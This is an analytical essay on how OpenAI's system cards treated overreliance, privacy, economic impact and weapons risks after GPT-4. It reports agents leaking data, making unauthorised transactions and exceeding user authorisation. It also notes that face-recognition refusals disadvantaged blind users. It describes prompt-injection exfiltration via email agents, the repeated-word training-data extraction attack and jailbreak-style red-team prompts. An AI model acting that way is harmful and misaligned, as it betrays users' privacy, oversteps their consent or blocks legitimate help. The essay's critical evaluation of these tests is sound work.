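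Long conversations are a better test of attachment than single replies, because attachment develops over time. But a simulated user can't become attached, so the test only measures whether the model encourages dependence. Real users could still become dependent on a model that doesn't encourage it, as many people become attached to things that give them no encouragement. Finding out whether that happens would take another study like the one of March 2025.

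### Missed errors and lost skills

OpenAI's tests of factual error, sycophancy and emotional reliance leave out a large part of the 2023 argument. None of them measures how many people notice a known mistake in an answer. None tracks over time whether people who use a model at work or school get worse at writing, programming or anything else without it. The trial with MIT did follow people over time, but it studied their emotional and social lives.

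The GPT-5 card shows that people can miss factual errors even when their task is to judge whether claims are true. To test its automated fact-checker, OpenAI had people assess the same claims independently, and they agreed with the checker 75% of the time. When OpenAI looked at the disagreements, it found that the checker tended to correctly identify more factual errors than the people had. OpenAI reasonably took this as a reason to trust the checker. It didn't publish how many errors the people missed, but ordinary users, who usually have something else to do, probably miss more.

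The question also matters for agents, models that act on a user's behalf. By default, Astra follows a policy of asking for approval before certain purchases and messages. In the simulated workplaces where OpenAI tested the model, the policy reduced unauthorised transactions from 6.8% to 4.3%. In real use, how much it protects users depends on whether they read each request properly. Someone who has approved fifty harmless requests may well approve the next one without reading it, which is the kind of overreliance OpenAI described in 2023.

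Experiments with people are expensive and slow, and a company that releases models every few weeks can't repeat them for each release. But OpenAI has run them for other risks. For the GPT-4o card, it surveyed more than 3,800 people to find out whether the model's voice could change their political preferences, and followed up a week later. A study of similar size could have measured how often people accept false answers.

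OpenAI could reply that hallucination rates are a good enough proxy, because users can't be misled by errors the model doesn't make, and the improvements are large enough to outweigh a good deal of carelessness. Suppose users of o3 failed to notice half of its false claims. GPT-5's reasoning version had a 65% lower rate of false claims, so even if its users noticed none of them, they would still form 30% fewer false beliefs from the same amount of reading.

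The same calculation is less reassuring for the fast version, whose rate was only 26% lower than GPT-4o's. An increase from 50% to 68% in the share of errors that users missed would cancel the whole gain. That increase seems plausible if OpenAI was right in 2023 that people check less as they come to trust a model. The calculation also assumes that people read the same number of answers and use them for the same things, but they are likely to ask a more reliable model more questions and trust it with more important ones.

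So hallucination rates are a reasonable proxy for the harm from wrong answers when a model improves a lot and people keep using it much as before. The proxy gets weaker as the improvements get smaller or people's habits change. OpenAI would need to study users to know which situation it is in.

They are no proxy for lost skills. A junior lawyer who has a model draft every contract may never learn to draft one, even if every draft is perfect. Perfect drafts may make this more likely, since regular mistakes would force the lawyer to learn enough to correct them.

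## What happened to privacy?

OpenAI kept privacy in its system cards but split it into narrower tests. Later cards include scores for whether models refuse to identify people by face or voice, how they handle requests for personal data, and whether agents leak information they find in an inbox. OpenAI has described its precautions against models retaining personal information from training, but has published very little data on how much they retain.

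### The two risks in the GPT-4 card

GPT-4's training data included publicly available text, some of it about people. OpenAI warned that its models might therefore contain information about anyone with a large presence on the public internet, such as celebrities and public figures. It didn't discuss private individuals whose details appear on only a page or two.

The other risk was that GPT-4 could combine facts that are harmless separately. OpenAI's example was an email address from Rutgers University, which is in New Jersey. GPT-4 could match the address to a phone number with a New Jersey area code "with high recall" (it found most of the correct matches), and it explained that it had used this connection. The match requires only public knowledge of where Rutgers is and which area codes belong to which state. It doesn't identify anyone, since many people share an area code, but OpenAI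 thought that someone with outside data could combine several such steps to try to identify a person.

OpenAI listed five precautions. It trained the model to reject these requests, removed personal information from the training data "where feasible", built automated evaluations, monitored and responded to users' attempts, and restricted this type of use in its terms and policies. The section has no results for any of them.

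Removing personal information helps with the first risk but hardly affects the second, because a model needs to know ordinary geography. OpenAI also hoped that future models able to take in more text at once would rely more on what the user supplies. That might also reduce the first risk, but it could easily make the second worse, because a user who pastes in a hundred pages of somebody's old posts gives the model much more to combine.

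### Faces, places and voices

The first privacy scores came six months after GPT-4, in OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023). OpenAI tested whether the model would identify people in photographs. It used public collections of celebrity faces and pictures of members of Congress, plus photos of its own employees to represent lesser-known people. It found that it could train the model to refuse such requests more than 98% of the time and reduce its accuracy at naming people to 0%.

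Without the refusals, the model could recognise prominent people such as OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, but not people with few pictures online, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI doesn't want GPT-4 to be used for facial recognition*. This limitation made it much less useful for surveillance than specialised face-search services such as Clearview AI and PimEyes.

The model's refusals disadvantaged blind people. Be My Eyes, which makes tools for people with impaired vision, tried the model with a test group that grew to 16,000 users. Many wanted to know what the people around them looked like, which sighted people can see at a glance. OpenAI let the product describe faces without naming anyone, and hoped to eventually find a way for blind users to identify people. The Stack, a technology news site, also quoted OpenAI asking whether models should identify public figures such as Alan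 Turing from images. The near-total refusal was therefore a cautious starting point that OpenAI expected to revisit.

OpenAI handled location differently, by measuring how well GPT-4V could tell where a photograph was taken. It found that the model could usually identify the city at most. OpenAI considered this reassuring because the model alone was unlikely to reveal someone's precise location.

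But this reassurance depended on the model being bad at the task. In April 2025, TechCrunch reported that people were using OpenAI's newly released o3 to identify the restaurant or bar in a photo from small visual clues. o3 could zoom in on parts of a picture and search the web, though it still made mistakes. This was roughly what GPT-4 had done with the Rutgers address, but with photographs, and a stalker could use this ability.

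For GPT-4o, OpenAI tested whether the model would identify people by their voices. It trained the model to refuse unless the content of the recording identifies the speaker or the words are a famous quotation. For example, the model should name Abraham Lincoln if a stranger recites "four score and seven years ago", but refuse to identify a celebrity saying an ordinary sentence.

Correct refusals rose from 83% in the early version to 98% in the released one. Correct answers to permitted requests rose from 70% to 83%, so the released model still got about one in six of these wrong. OpenAI also tested whether the model would refuse to guess things a voice can't reveal, such as religion or intelligence, and give only hedged answers about accents. It did so 84% of the time, up from 60%. The remaining errors matter for privacy because OpenAI listed surveillance among the possible harms of guessing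 a speaker's accent or nationality.

Identifying someone from a face or voice takes a single request, which a model can recognise and refuse. Combining clues is harder to refuse. Someone could ask where a university is, then which area codes serve that state, then which phone numbers on a list have those codes. A model should answer the first two questions.

### Requests for personal data

By 2025, personal data was a standard category in OpenAI's tests for forbidden content. The August 2025 GPT-5 card has two such categories. GPT-5's reasoning version did slightly worse than o3 on "personal-data" and slightly better on "personal-data/restricted", but OpenAI said neither difference was statistically significant.

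OpenAI was then moving to harder tests, based on difficult conversations from real use. Its October 2025 addendum has scores for two versions of ChatGPT's default model, and so does OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), published about two weeks later. The table shows the share of responses that didn't break OpenAI's policy on personal data.

| Model | October addendum | November addendum |
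|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 default model, 15 August version | 0.876 | 0.966 |
| GPT-5 default model, 3 October version | 0.908 | 1.000 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | not included | 1.000 |

The same two versions have different scores in the two documents. OpenAI had warned that its new evaluations might change over time, so it may have altered the conversations or the grading. Only scores in the same column are comparable, and comparing 0.876 from one document with 1.000 from the other would overstate the progress.

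Even within the November column, the improvement may be tiny. One failure in 29 conversations would give 0.966, so in a test that small the whole gain would be one conversation. OpenAI didn't state the size of the test in that addendum, so it could be larger.

The score also combines the two risks from 2023. It counts replies that break the rules, whether the model had memorized a home address, found it online or inferred it from other facts. That is a reasonable way to judge how ChatGPT behaves, but it doesn't show what personal information the model has memorized.

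### Agents and private data

OpenAI returned to the risk of combining information in its February 2025 system card for deep research, an agent that searches many websites and compiles a report. Details that reveal little separately can together give a full picture of someone's life, and deep research is designed to gather scattered details. OpenAI said it had strengthened the protections for personal information published online.

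Much of the later testing concerns leaks. An agent that reads a user's email may come across a prompt injection, an instruction that an attacker has hidden in a message or web page. The attacker might tell the agent to open a web address with the user's private text written into it, which would send the text to the attacker's server.

For GPT-5, OpenAI blocked this route by restricting the browser. After the model uses a connector, which links it to an outside service such as email, it can open only saved copies of web pages, so browsing no longer sends live requests. This is more dependable than training because it works even if the trick succeeds on the model. OpenAI said it might change the approach as its other protections improved.

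In OpenAI's simulated workplaces, Astra leaked data in 4.3% of cases, compared with 14.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI added its policy on asking for confirmation, Sol's rate fell to 8.8%, but Astra's barely changed, at 4.5%. With the policy in place, leaking data was Astra's most common failure of the seven kinds OpenAI counted. Perhaps many of the remaining leaks happen in actions that Astra doesn't identify as needing confirmation.

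On 29 September 2026, OpenAI added an appendix to the Astra card about "dots", always-on agents that work across a user's email, text messages and other services. In one test, OpenAI ran 100 simulations, each with 500 emails, including 166 attacks meant to make the agent disclose private information, forward mail or divert payments. None of the 16,600 attacks succeeded. In another test, an automated attacker kept rewriting a single email based on the agent's reactions and failed in all 2,638 valid attempts. But human testers found weaknesses in how the agents handled sensitive disclosures, and OpenAI changed the confirmation policy in response.

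Mistakes without an attacker were more common. OpenAI gave the agents a series of related tasks and checked whether they went beyond what the user had authorised, for example by carrying information from one task into an unrelated one. It flagged moderate violations in 8.6% of samples with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% with ten. It found no severe leaks. Still, people who use one assistant for everything could reasonably worry about details of a medical appointment turning up in an email to their landlord.

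These agent tests mostly protect the user or the user's employer, not strangers the user might want to identify, who may never have used ChatGPT.

### What the models keep from their training data

For years, OpenAI has repeated an unquantified claim about filtering its training data. In the GPT-4o card, OpenAI wrote that it used "advanced data filtering processes to reduce personal information". The same wording is in the GPT-5 card and in OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant* (2026). In the section on Astra's training data, the claim is only a clause. OpenAI doesn't state in any of these passages how much personal information the filters removed or how much was left, and outsiders can't check without the data.

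In November 2023, researchers outside OpenAI showed why the remainder matters. Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. After a while, it began to produce passages from its training data instead, some with real people's contact details. The team extracted more than 10,000 distinct memorised passages for about $200. The model was GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the result doesn't show how often GPT-4 or later models would do this.

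OpenAI came closest to addressing this in its December 2024 card for o1, its first reasoning model. It reported that the o1 models refused at or near 100% of the time when asked to reproduce training data. But Nasr and colleagues had asked for a repeated word rather than training data, so there was no obvious reason to refuse. A model could refuse every direct request for training data and still be vulnerable to this kind of attack.

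To measure extraction, OpenAI would have to attack a model in many ways and compare the output with the model's training data. The outside team had to build its own huge collection of web text for the comparison, and could confirm only passages that were in it. OpenAI is much better placed to do this because it has the actual training data.

OpenAI has published more about its methods outside the cards. According to its two-page overview, *Privacy designed with intelligence* (2025), the company first excludes websites that mainly collect personal data, then removes duplicates (models memorise repeated text more easily) and masks the personal details that remain. After the main training, it teaches models to refuse requests for private information and to avoid repeating training data. People can also ask OpenAI to remove verifiable personal data from a model's outputs, which is not the same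 as removing it from the model. The overview contains no figures for any of these steps.

In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a small model that people can download and run on their own computers. Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI Releases Privacy Filter Model to Redact Personal Data* (2026) covered the release. The filter labels personal information in a text in one pass, using eight categories: names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. It uses context to separate public information from details about private individuals. OpenAI itself uses a fine-tuned version.

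This time OpenAI published numbers. On a corrected version of a public benchmark, the filter found 98.08% of the personal details, and 96.79% of what it masked was in fact personal. OpenAI also tested it in several languages and on adversarial text.

Those are strong results, but the benchmark is easier than some real text. On a specialised test, the filter's combined score for finding details and avoiding false alarms was 54% before OpenAI gave it extra training and 96% afterwards. Even a filter that caught 98% of personal details would miss 20 million in a training set that contained a billion.

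Privacy Filter is useful evidence that OpenAI can remove most personal details from text, which is relevant to the first 2023 risk. It isn't evidence about what GPT-5 or Astra memorised, so it doesn't meet the requirement that evidence concern a named model.

The filter does less for the second risk. OpenAI warns that it is not an anonymisation tool and can miss uncommon identifiers. Even when it works perfectly, the masked text may mention a rare job, a small town and an unusual illness, and a capable model might identify the person from those details alone.

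## What happened to economic impact?

OpenAI publishes far more about AI and work than it did in 2023, but mostly in papers, reports and datasets separate from its system cards. Most of this research covers what models can do and what people ask ChatGPT for, and much less covers what has happened to workers. There is no confirmed link between any economic finding and the release of a model.

### What OpenAI expected in 2023

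When GPT-4 came out, most studies of earlier models had looked at how those models help people work, for example by training call-centre staff or assisting with writing and code. OpenAI warned in the economic section of the GPT-4 card that GPT-4 or its successors might also automate some jobs. It expected GPT-4 to eventually affect even work that takes years of education and experience, such as legal services.

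Wages might fall too, because people would be competing with a cheap model. OpenAI noted that earlier automation had increased inequality and affected some groups more than others, and thought this could happen again in several ways. Infrastructure, social networks and how well the model represents someone's language and culture would influence who got access and who benefited. Control of training data could also shift power between companies.

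The section's most original argument is that GPT-4 could entrench existing businesses. OpenAI asked the model for the best bagel place in New York, with the temperature (the setting that controls how much answers vary) at zero, and got a single answer. ChatGPT also showed only one response to each question, and the model's knowledge ended with its training data. A chatbot that gives everyone the same name sends all the customers to one shop, whereas a page of search results leaves some room for a new one.

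OpenAI ended the section by listing three ways it was investing in monitoring GPT-4's effects: experiments on how access to models changes workers' performance on more complex tasks, surveys of users and of firms building on its technology, and a programme to give researchers access. It set no dates and didn't commit to publishing the results, so these are promises only in a loose sense, though they are more specific than anything else in the section.

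### What models can do at work

OpenAI published *GPTs are GPTs* (2023) three days after releasing GPT-4. The paper fits OpenAI's promise in the technical report to share early ideas on projecting economic effects. The researchers used a rubric to judge how closely each occupation's tasks matched what language models can do, combining human judgement with classifications by GPT-4. They estimated that about 80% of American workers could have at least 10% of their tasks affected, and around 19% could have at least half affected.

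The researchers counted a task as exposed if a language model could affect it, either directly or with extra software. These figures therefore don't forecast job losses. A paralegal with half her tasks exposed would have the same exposure score whether she lost her job or worked faster and took on more clients.

Two years later, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested models on work products instead of estimating what they might do. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. The tasks cover 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* gives examples such as using reference files to make a spreadsheet, a slide deck or posts for social media. Experts then compared the results and explained in writing which they preferred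 and why.

The version of *GDPval* presented at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, reports that models' performance on the test was improving roughly linearly and that the best models were approaching industry experts in the quality of their work. OpenAI released 220 of the tasks and a public automated grading service, so outsiders can run part of the test.

This is much better evidence of capability than a rubric, because a specialist can look at the spreadsheet and find the mistake. But the tasks come with instructions and reference files, whereas much of a professional's day goes into working out what the client wants. If a report is slightly clumsy or contains a ruinous error, a simple preference also counts both as the same kind of loss. As Transformer points out, 44 occupations are also far from representative of the workforce.

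OpenAI reasonably presented GDPval as the next step in a series of tests that began with exam questions and moved on to fixing software and doing paid freelance programming. A higher score is good news in that series, but in the 2023 section it would have been a reason to worry about people's jobs, and the test results don't show which interpretation is right.

### What people use ChatGPT for

In September 2025, researchers from OpenAI and Harvard published a study of how people use ChatGPT. A summary, *How People Are Using ChatGPT* (2025), reports that about 30% of the 1.5 million conversations they analysed were related to work. Writing was the most common work task. The study is also relevant to the 2023 worry about unequal access, because it found that gender gaps were narrowing and that use was growing especially fast in low- and middle-income countries.

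Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's chief economist since 2024, was hopeful in Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI researchers see current chatbot use supporting — not replacing — workers* (2025). He compared ChatGPT to the internet and expected some disruption, but said most people were using ChatGPT to find information or to help them make a decision.

That is a fair description of the conversations, but they are poor evidence of whether workers have been replaced. If an insurer replaced fifty claims clerks with software built on an OpenAI model, the clerks' own ChatGPT histories might not show it.

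OpenAI's 2026 studies examined use at work more closely. *How agents are transforming work* (2026) is about Codex, an agent that began as a coding tool. By May 2026, 70.2% of the individual users in the sample had made at least one request that would take a person more than an hour, and 25.6% had made one that would take more than eight hours. A language model estimated these times, and OpenAI asked readers to treat them as directional. The estimates cover the work users requested, which may be more than the usable work they got back.

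According to the same post, the average lawyer or recruiter at OpenAI generated more than 85% of their output with Codex, measured in tokens, the pieces of text a model produces. Engineering or coding made up more than a quarter of what people in business functions did with Codex. OpenAI is an unusual employer because it is an AI company with nearly unlimited access to its own product, but it expects other workplaces to follow.

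Chin and Richmond (2026), in *Work at the Frontier*, looked for the same mixing of jobs elsewhere. They matched more than 800,000 work-related messages to a standard list of work activities. The messages came from American users who had given their occupation when signing up for a business account. They classed 61.5% of the messages as generic work, such as emails and scheduling, 21.8% as work from the user's own occupation, and 16.8% as work from another occupation, such as a salesperson analysing a customer dataset that once went to an analyst.

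The headline figure in Axios' *Workers are crossing job boundaries with AI, OpenAI research shows* (2026) was 44%, which excludes generic messages. Both numbers are correct, but the smaller one better reflects an ordinary day. The share of messages outside the user's occupation was 35.2% for designers and 18.5% for engineers. Among people with typical message volumes, it was slightly higher in the smallest workspaces than in the largest, perhaps because people there had no specialist to ask.

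Chin and Richmond cautioned that they had not estimated which occupations would gain or lose jobs. Their result may be more relevant to overreliance than to employment, since people who use ChatGPT for work outside their occupation are less likely to spot its mistakes. Chin and Richmond recommended training workers to evaluate such output and setting up clear review processes. A September follow-up, OpenAI's *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (2026), reports that some of these tasks from outside people's occupations become a regular part of their AI use.

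OpenAI also releases usage data for others to analyse in a series called Signals, which it said it would update quarterly. OpenAI's *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (26 October 2026) covers consumers' use of ChatGPT for 165 work activities in nearly 100 countries. Researchers can match the data to other economic indicators. Releasing this data is probably the most useful thing OpenAI has done for independent economists, because they can study questions that OpenAI didn't choose.

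### What has happened to workers

Only one of OpenAI's main publications on work compares its predictions with employment figures. Richmond (2026), in *The AI jobs transition framework*, argued that exposure alone is too blunt a measure and added two others. One is whether the job needs a person, because of a licence, a relationship of trust or physical work. The other is demand elasticity, or how much more of something people buy when it gets cheaper. If a 10% price cut leads people to buy 15% more, the elasticity is -1.5, and a more productive worker may still have plenty to do.

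Lawyers are an example of how the measures combine. The law requires a human for much of their work, so AI is unlikely to replace them outright. But if each lawyer can handle many more cases and lower fees attract few new clients, firms will need fewer lawyers. This is a more careful version of what OpenAI said about legal services in 2023.

Richmond sorted 921 American occupations into four groups. In the table, "AI could affect" is the share of working time spent on exposed tasks, and "seen in ChatGPT" is the share spent on exposed tasks that also appear in work-related conversations from late 2025. The examples come from Axios' *New AI jobs risk paper posits less doom and gloom* (2026).

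| Group | Share of jobs | AI could affect | Seen in ChatGPT | Unemployment, early 2024 | Unemployment, early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High automation risk (data entry, bookkeeping) | 18% | 90.0% | 23.8% | 3.3% | 3.6% |
| Will reorganise, perhaps with fewer workers (human resources) | 24% | 67.1% | 14.9% | 2.9% | 3.2% |
| Could grow with AI (software developers) | 12% | 72.4% | 22.7% | 3.5% | 3.8% |
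| Less immediate change (teachers, home health aides) | 46% | 27.4% | 6.4% | 4.5% | 5.1% |

ChatGPT usage mostly follows exposure, the measure Richmond called too blunt, and does little to separate the jobs at high risk from those that could grow. Richmond treated the usage data as support for the framework because use is about three times higher in high-risk jobs than in jobs with less immediate change. But AI could also affect about three times as much of the working time in high-risk jobs. Dividing use by this potential removes most of the difference, leaving 26% for high-risk jobs and 23% for those with less immediate change. The figure for jobs that could grow is 31%.

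The elasticities are the weakest part. Richmond had one of OpenAI's models estimate them from descriptions of each occupation, and called the results rough proxies that can't replace good causal evidence. The report calls them largely consistent with published research, but one study it uses for comparison found an elasticity of -0.72 for teachers in Wisconsin, while the model's estimates for teachers were between -0.3 and -0.45. An error of that size could move some occupations from one group to another.

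Actual unemployment rose by 0.3 percentage points in the high-risk group and by 0.6 points in the group with less immediate change, which is not the pattern people fear. Richmond concluded that AI was still hard to link clearly to the overall labour market, that this could change quickly, and that the four groups were not forecasts of job losses.

The table leaves out graduates who have never had a job, though, because Richmond grouped the unemployed by their most recent occupation. It also leaves out people who have given up looking for work, because they don't count as unemployed. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that unemployment among recent graduates reached 5.6% in early 2026, 1.6 percentage points higher than three years before. It also cites some evidence that AI is reducing demand for new hires, which makes sense because junior staff often do the routine research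 and writing that models can now do. If firms adjust to AI by hiring fewer people rather than by firing, the harm would appear first among people the table leaves out.

The graduates' difficulties may have other causes. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* lists several ways exposed occupations could differ from others, including over-hiring during the pandemic, suitability for remote work and the effects of tariffs. It adds that past technologies took years or decades to show up in economic data. For now, neither reassuring nor alarming tables deserve much confidence.

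None of these measures covers wages, which OpenAI specifically worried about in 2023. If a bookkeeper kept her job at two-thirds of her old salary, the table would not show the loss. Richmond acknowledged that the framework doesn't fully capture how pay would respond across the economy.

### The dispute over the research team

Fortune (2024) reported that in October 2024 OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team, which included an economic research group. OpenAI's economists moved elsewhere in the company. A more serious dispute arose a year later over which results the economists could publish.

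In December 2025, Wired reported that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on AI's negative economic effects. beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* reproduces the opening of the article, which relied on four people who spoke anonymously. They said the change had contributed to at least two members of the economic research team leaving.

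One of the two was Tom Cunningham, who left in September 2025. In a farewell message to colleagues, he described a tension between doing serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI in a Bad Light* reported that he then joined METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

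Shortly after Cunningham left, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, sent a memo about research on "hard subjects". Briefly's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth*, a digest of a Futurism article, summarises his view that OpenAI should build solutions as well as publish. Kwon wrote that he wasn't against discussing such subjects. He argued that people expect OpenAI to take responsibility for the outcomes of AI because it puts AI into the world.

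This principle has some merit, since a company that might put people out of work should do more than write papers about it. But it also gives managers a reason to delay an awkward finding until they have a programme to announce with it. Kwon's memo is compatible with either practice.

OpenAI denied any retreat and said it had only expanded the team's scope. In a statement quoted in Briefly's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*, the company described the team's work as rigorous analysis of both the benefits of AI and its effects on society. These accounts could both be true, since a team can take on more subjects and also become more careful about which results it releases.

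The 2026 publications count against the strongest version of the allegation. An OpenAI report puts 18% of American jobs at relatively high risk of automation and another 24% in a group where employment may shrink. A marketing department would be unlikely to choose that message. In the report's introduction, Chatterji warned against both understating the long-run impact and exaggerating immediate disruption. OpenAI's *The “How” and “Why”*, a post by the research team, lists layoffs and the distribution of economic power among the subjects the team studies.

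But the allegation is about findings that OpenAI didn't publish, so published reports can't disprove it. The research also still seems to serve the company's public case. OpenAI's website files both *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026), the post that presents Richmond's framework, and the September report on borrowed tasks under "Global Affairs". Chatterji has also argued publicly that exposure to AI doesn't make a worker replaceable (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Economist Says Jobs Data Disproves AI Unemployment Fears*). His argument is sound, but the company that employs him as its senior economist benefits when people believe it.

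The suggested citation for the October 2026 data still lists Cunningham as an author, more than a year after he left (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026, *OpenAI Signals v3.0*). Signals builds on the 2025 usage study, so this is probably credit for his earlier work and not a sign that the disagreement is over.

Promising in advance to publish studies, whatever their results, would answer the critics better than publishing more reports. Economists who run field experiments often register their plans beforehand for this reason.

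### Did the research inform releases?

The GPT-4o system card mentions economic impact only in passing. It is unconfirmed whether OpenAI included GDPval or any labour-market measure in a later card, or reported them only in launch posts.

It is also unconfirmed whether an economic finding has ever delayed or changed a release. Richmond's recommendations are for policymakers and include early-warning systems, retraining and better statistics. None concerns when or how OpenAI should release a model. For biological weapons, OpenAI has thresholds that trigger safeguards, but a similar threshold for unemployment would be hard to write because the effect appears long after the release and also depends on other companies' models.

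The four tests for a topic that has moved give mixed results.

| Publication | Same question as in 2023? | About a named model? | Out by the model's release? | Does OpenAI return to it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *GPTs are GPTs* | Partly: which tasks models could affect | No, about language models in general | No, three days after GPT-4 | Partly: the 2026 framework reuses its ratings |
| Usage studies and Signals | Partly: how people use AI at work and who has access | No, about ChatGPT and Codex as products | Not tied to a release | Yes |
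| GDPval | Partly: whether models can do professional work | Yes | Unconfirmed for later models | Unconfirmed for each new model |
| Richmond's framework | Yes | No, about AI in general | Not tied to a release | Planned for the usage measure |

The framework comes closest to addressing the 2023 question, and GDPval is the nearest thing to a test that OpenAI could put in a system card, but neither does both. Someone deciding whether to bring a new model into an office can learn a good deal from this research about AI and jobs, but very little about what the new model changes.

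A short section in each card could fix much of this. OpenAI already has the GDPval test, so it could report the model's score by occupation, compare it with the previous model's, and name the occupations where the score rose most. Unions, employers and governments could then see which occupations to examine first, though the scores wouldn't predict layoffs.

### The promises from 2023

OpenAI's record is weakest on the experiments it promised. An experiment on worker performance would give some people a model, have others work without it, and compare the results. GDPval instead compares models with professionals, and the usage studies have no comparison group. OpenAI (2025) announced a new research collaboration on jobs and productivity, and reported that ChatGPT had saved teachers nearly six hours a week and Pennsylvania state workers an average of 95 minutes a day. These figures don't show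 whether the work got better or worse. OpenAI did compare people working with and without a model in GPT-4o's biological-threat tests.

OpenAI has mostly used its own usage records instead of surveys. These records show what people do with ChatGPT better than a questionnaire would, since people often forget what they typed. They are worse at showing what firms do as a result. Only an employer can explain why it didn't fill a vacancy, and that explanation won't be in any message to ChatGPT. OpenAI has therefore fulfilled the purpose of this promise in part.

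OpenAI has done best on access for researchers. Besides the Signals data, OpenAI (2026) launched an Economic Research Exchange in June 2026, in which selected outside economists work on projects using its tools and datasets. It named the first group by 5 August. OpenAI chooses the projects, and the arrangement includes milestones and review processes. In the announcement, OpenAI promises independent evidence but doesn't specify whether it can stop a researcher from publishing an unwelcome result, which was the central issue in the dispute with its own economists.

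None of these studies follows up on the bagel argument, although the team now lists the distribution of economic power among its topics. Web search has since weakened half of the argument, because ChatGPT can now find a shop that opened last month. But it may still send most people to the same shop. OpenAI could study this with little effort by asking ChatGPT for recommendations in a hundred cities, counting how often each business comes up, and repeating the test with every new model.

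## What happened to conventional weapons?

The GPT-4 system card names conventional weapons in a heading but includes no test of how much the model helps people get or make them, so later cards had little to remove. Guns and ordinary explosives now come up, if anywhere, in tests of whether a model refuses violent or illegal requests. OpenAI has tracked biological weapons much more closely, and in April 2025 it moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a lower tier of monitoring.

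### A heading and a footnote

The section is titled "Proliferation of Conventional and Unconventional Weapons", but it discusses conventional weapons only in a footnote to the title. OpenAI wrote there that it was focusing on unconventional weapons, and added that models like GPT-4 can also contribute to the proliferation of conventional ones, such as small arms.

OpenAI's definition of proliferation left little room for conventional weapons. It came from NATO and covers only nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological weapons, along with related materials and means of delivery. Gaulkin (2023), in *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things*, thought GPT-4's might be the first Silicon Valley product announcement to cite that definition.

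The "Harmful content" section includes guns, in the request for unlicensed firearms that only the launch version refused. The tester presented it as a post on a gun-rights forum and told the model to ignore the law. OpenAI also published an early answer to a question about making a bomb, next to a later refusal. These examples show that OpenAI changed the model's behaviour, but not whether the early answers were accurate or any more useful than a web search.

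OpenAI reported much more about the four unconventional types. It thought GPT-4's information would be most useful to individuals and groups without scientific training. The model could criticise a user's plan for acquiring materials and point to companies more likely to break American export rules. But its answers, especially the longer ones, were often vague, impractical or wrong, and it repeated popular misconceptions about radioactivity. OpenAI also noted that information is only one "ingredient" of a weapon, and that export controls and licensing make the equipment hard to get.

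One of the testers, Lauren Kahn of the Council on Foreign Relations, spent about ten hours with GPT-4, mostly with a version that lacked the safety training. She wanted to know whether it was much more dangerous than Google, and told Gaulkin that she "didn't think it was that scary". Her subject was unintended conflict between countries, and she looked at disinformation, hacking, and the corruption of data to disrupt military systems. OpenAI discussed none of these in the weapons section.

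Sarah Shoker, who worked on the weapons testing at OpenAI, said on Twitter that the company wanted to inform good-faith readers without informing bad actors. That is a good reason to publish few examples, but it doesn't justify leaving out how many questions the testers asked, since that number wouldn't help anyone build a weapon.

### What happened to the unconventional weapons

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* put all four types of unconventional weapons into one tracked category and graded the risk from low to critical. The 2025 *Preparedness Framework* separated them again.

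| Weapons | GPT-4 card, March 2023 | First framework, December 2023 | Second framework, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | Red teaming | Tracked category | Tracked category |
| Chemical | Red teaming | Tracked category | Tracked category, judged mainly by biological tests |
| Nuclear and radiological | Red teaming | Tracked category | Research category |
| Conventional | Footnote | Not listed | Not listed |

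A model reaches the "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons if it gives a novice meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021 did. OpenAI must then have strong safeguards in place before releasing the model. A model reaches the "Critical" threshold if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could complete the whole process of creating a biological threat without human intervention. At that level, OpenAI says it will halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

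The 2021 baseline is sensible. If OpenAI compared each model only with the one before, a series of small improvements could add up to a large increase in risk without any single model appearing to add much.

Chemical weapons get less attention in the category than its name suggests. OpenAI wrote that it would prioritise biological evaluations, because biological threats could be more severe, and use the results as indicators for the whole category. This saves effort, but biology scores could understate a model's ability in chemistry.

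OpenAI was still testing for nuclear and radiological risk in December 2024. For the o1 card, it had nine specialists question a version of the model that had no safety refusals. A senior member of the company's national security team found the specialists, and OpenAI screened them for relevant experience in industry and government.

Four months later, OpenAI made nuclear and radiological weapons a research category, an area it studies without setting the thresholds it sets for tracked categories. It argued that the expertise needed for a working nuclear weapon is classified, that fissile material and specialised equipment are hard to obtain, and that nobody can fully study the problem outside a classified setting. It planned to consult American national security officials and keep testing whether its models refuse high-risk questions about building weapons.

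These reasons are good ones for nuclear weapons, but they apply less well to radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. OpenAI called the two risks related but distinct, and said it would prioritise nuclear risk because it is probably much more severe. Radiological weapons therefore lost their tracked status largely because nuclear weapons are difficult to study.

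All four types appear together again in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal obligations on severe risks, so OpenAI still recognises nuclear and radiological weapons as a risk. It is unconfirmed whether any system card since April 2025 has reported a test of nuclear or radiological capabilities.

### Refusal and added ability

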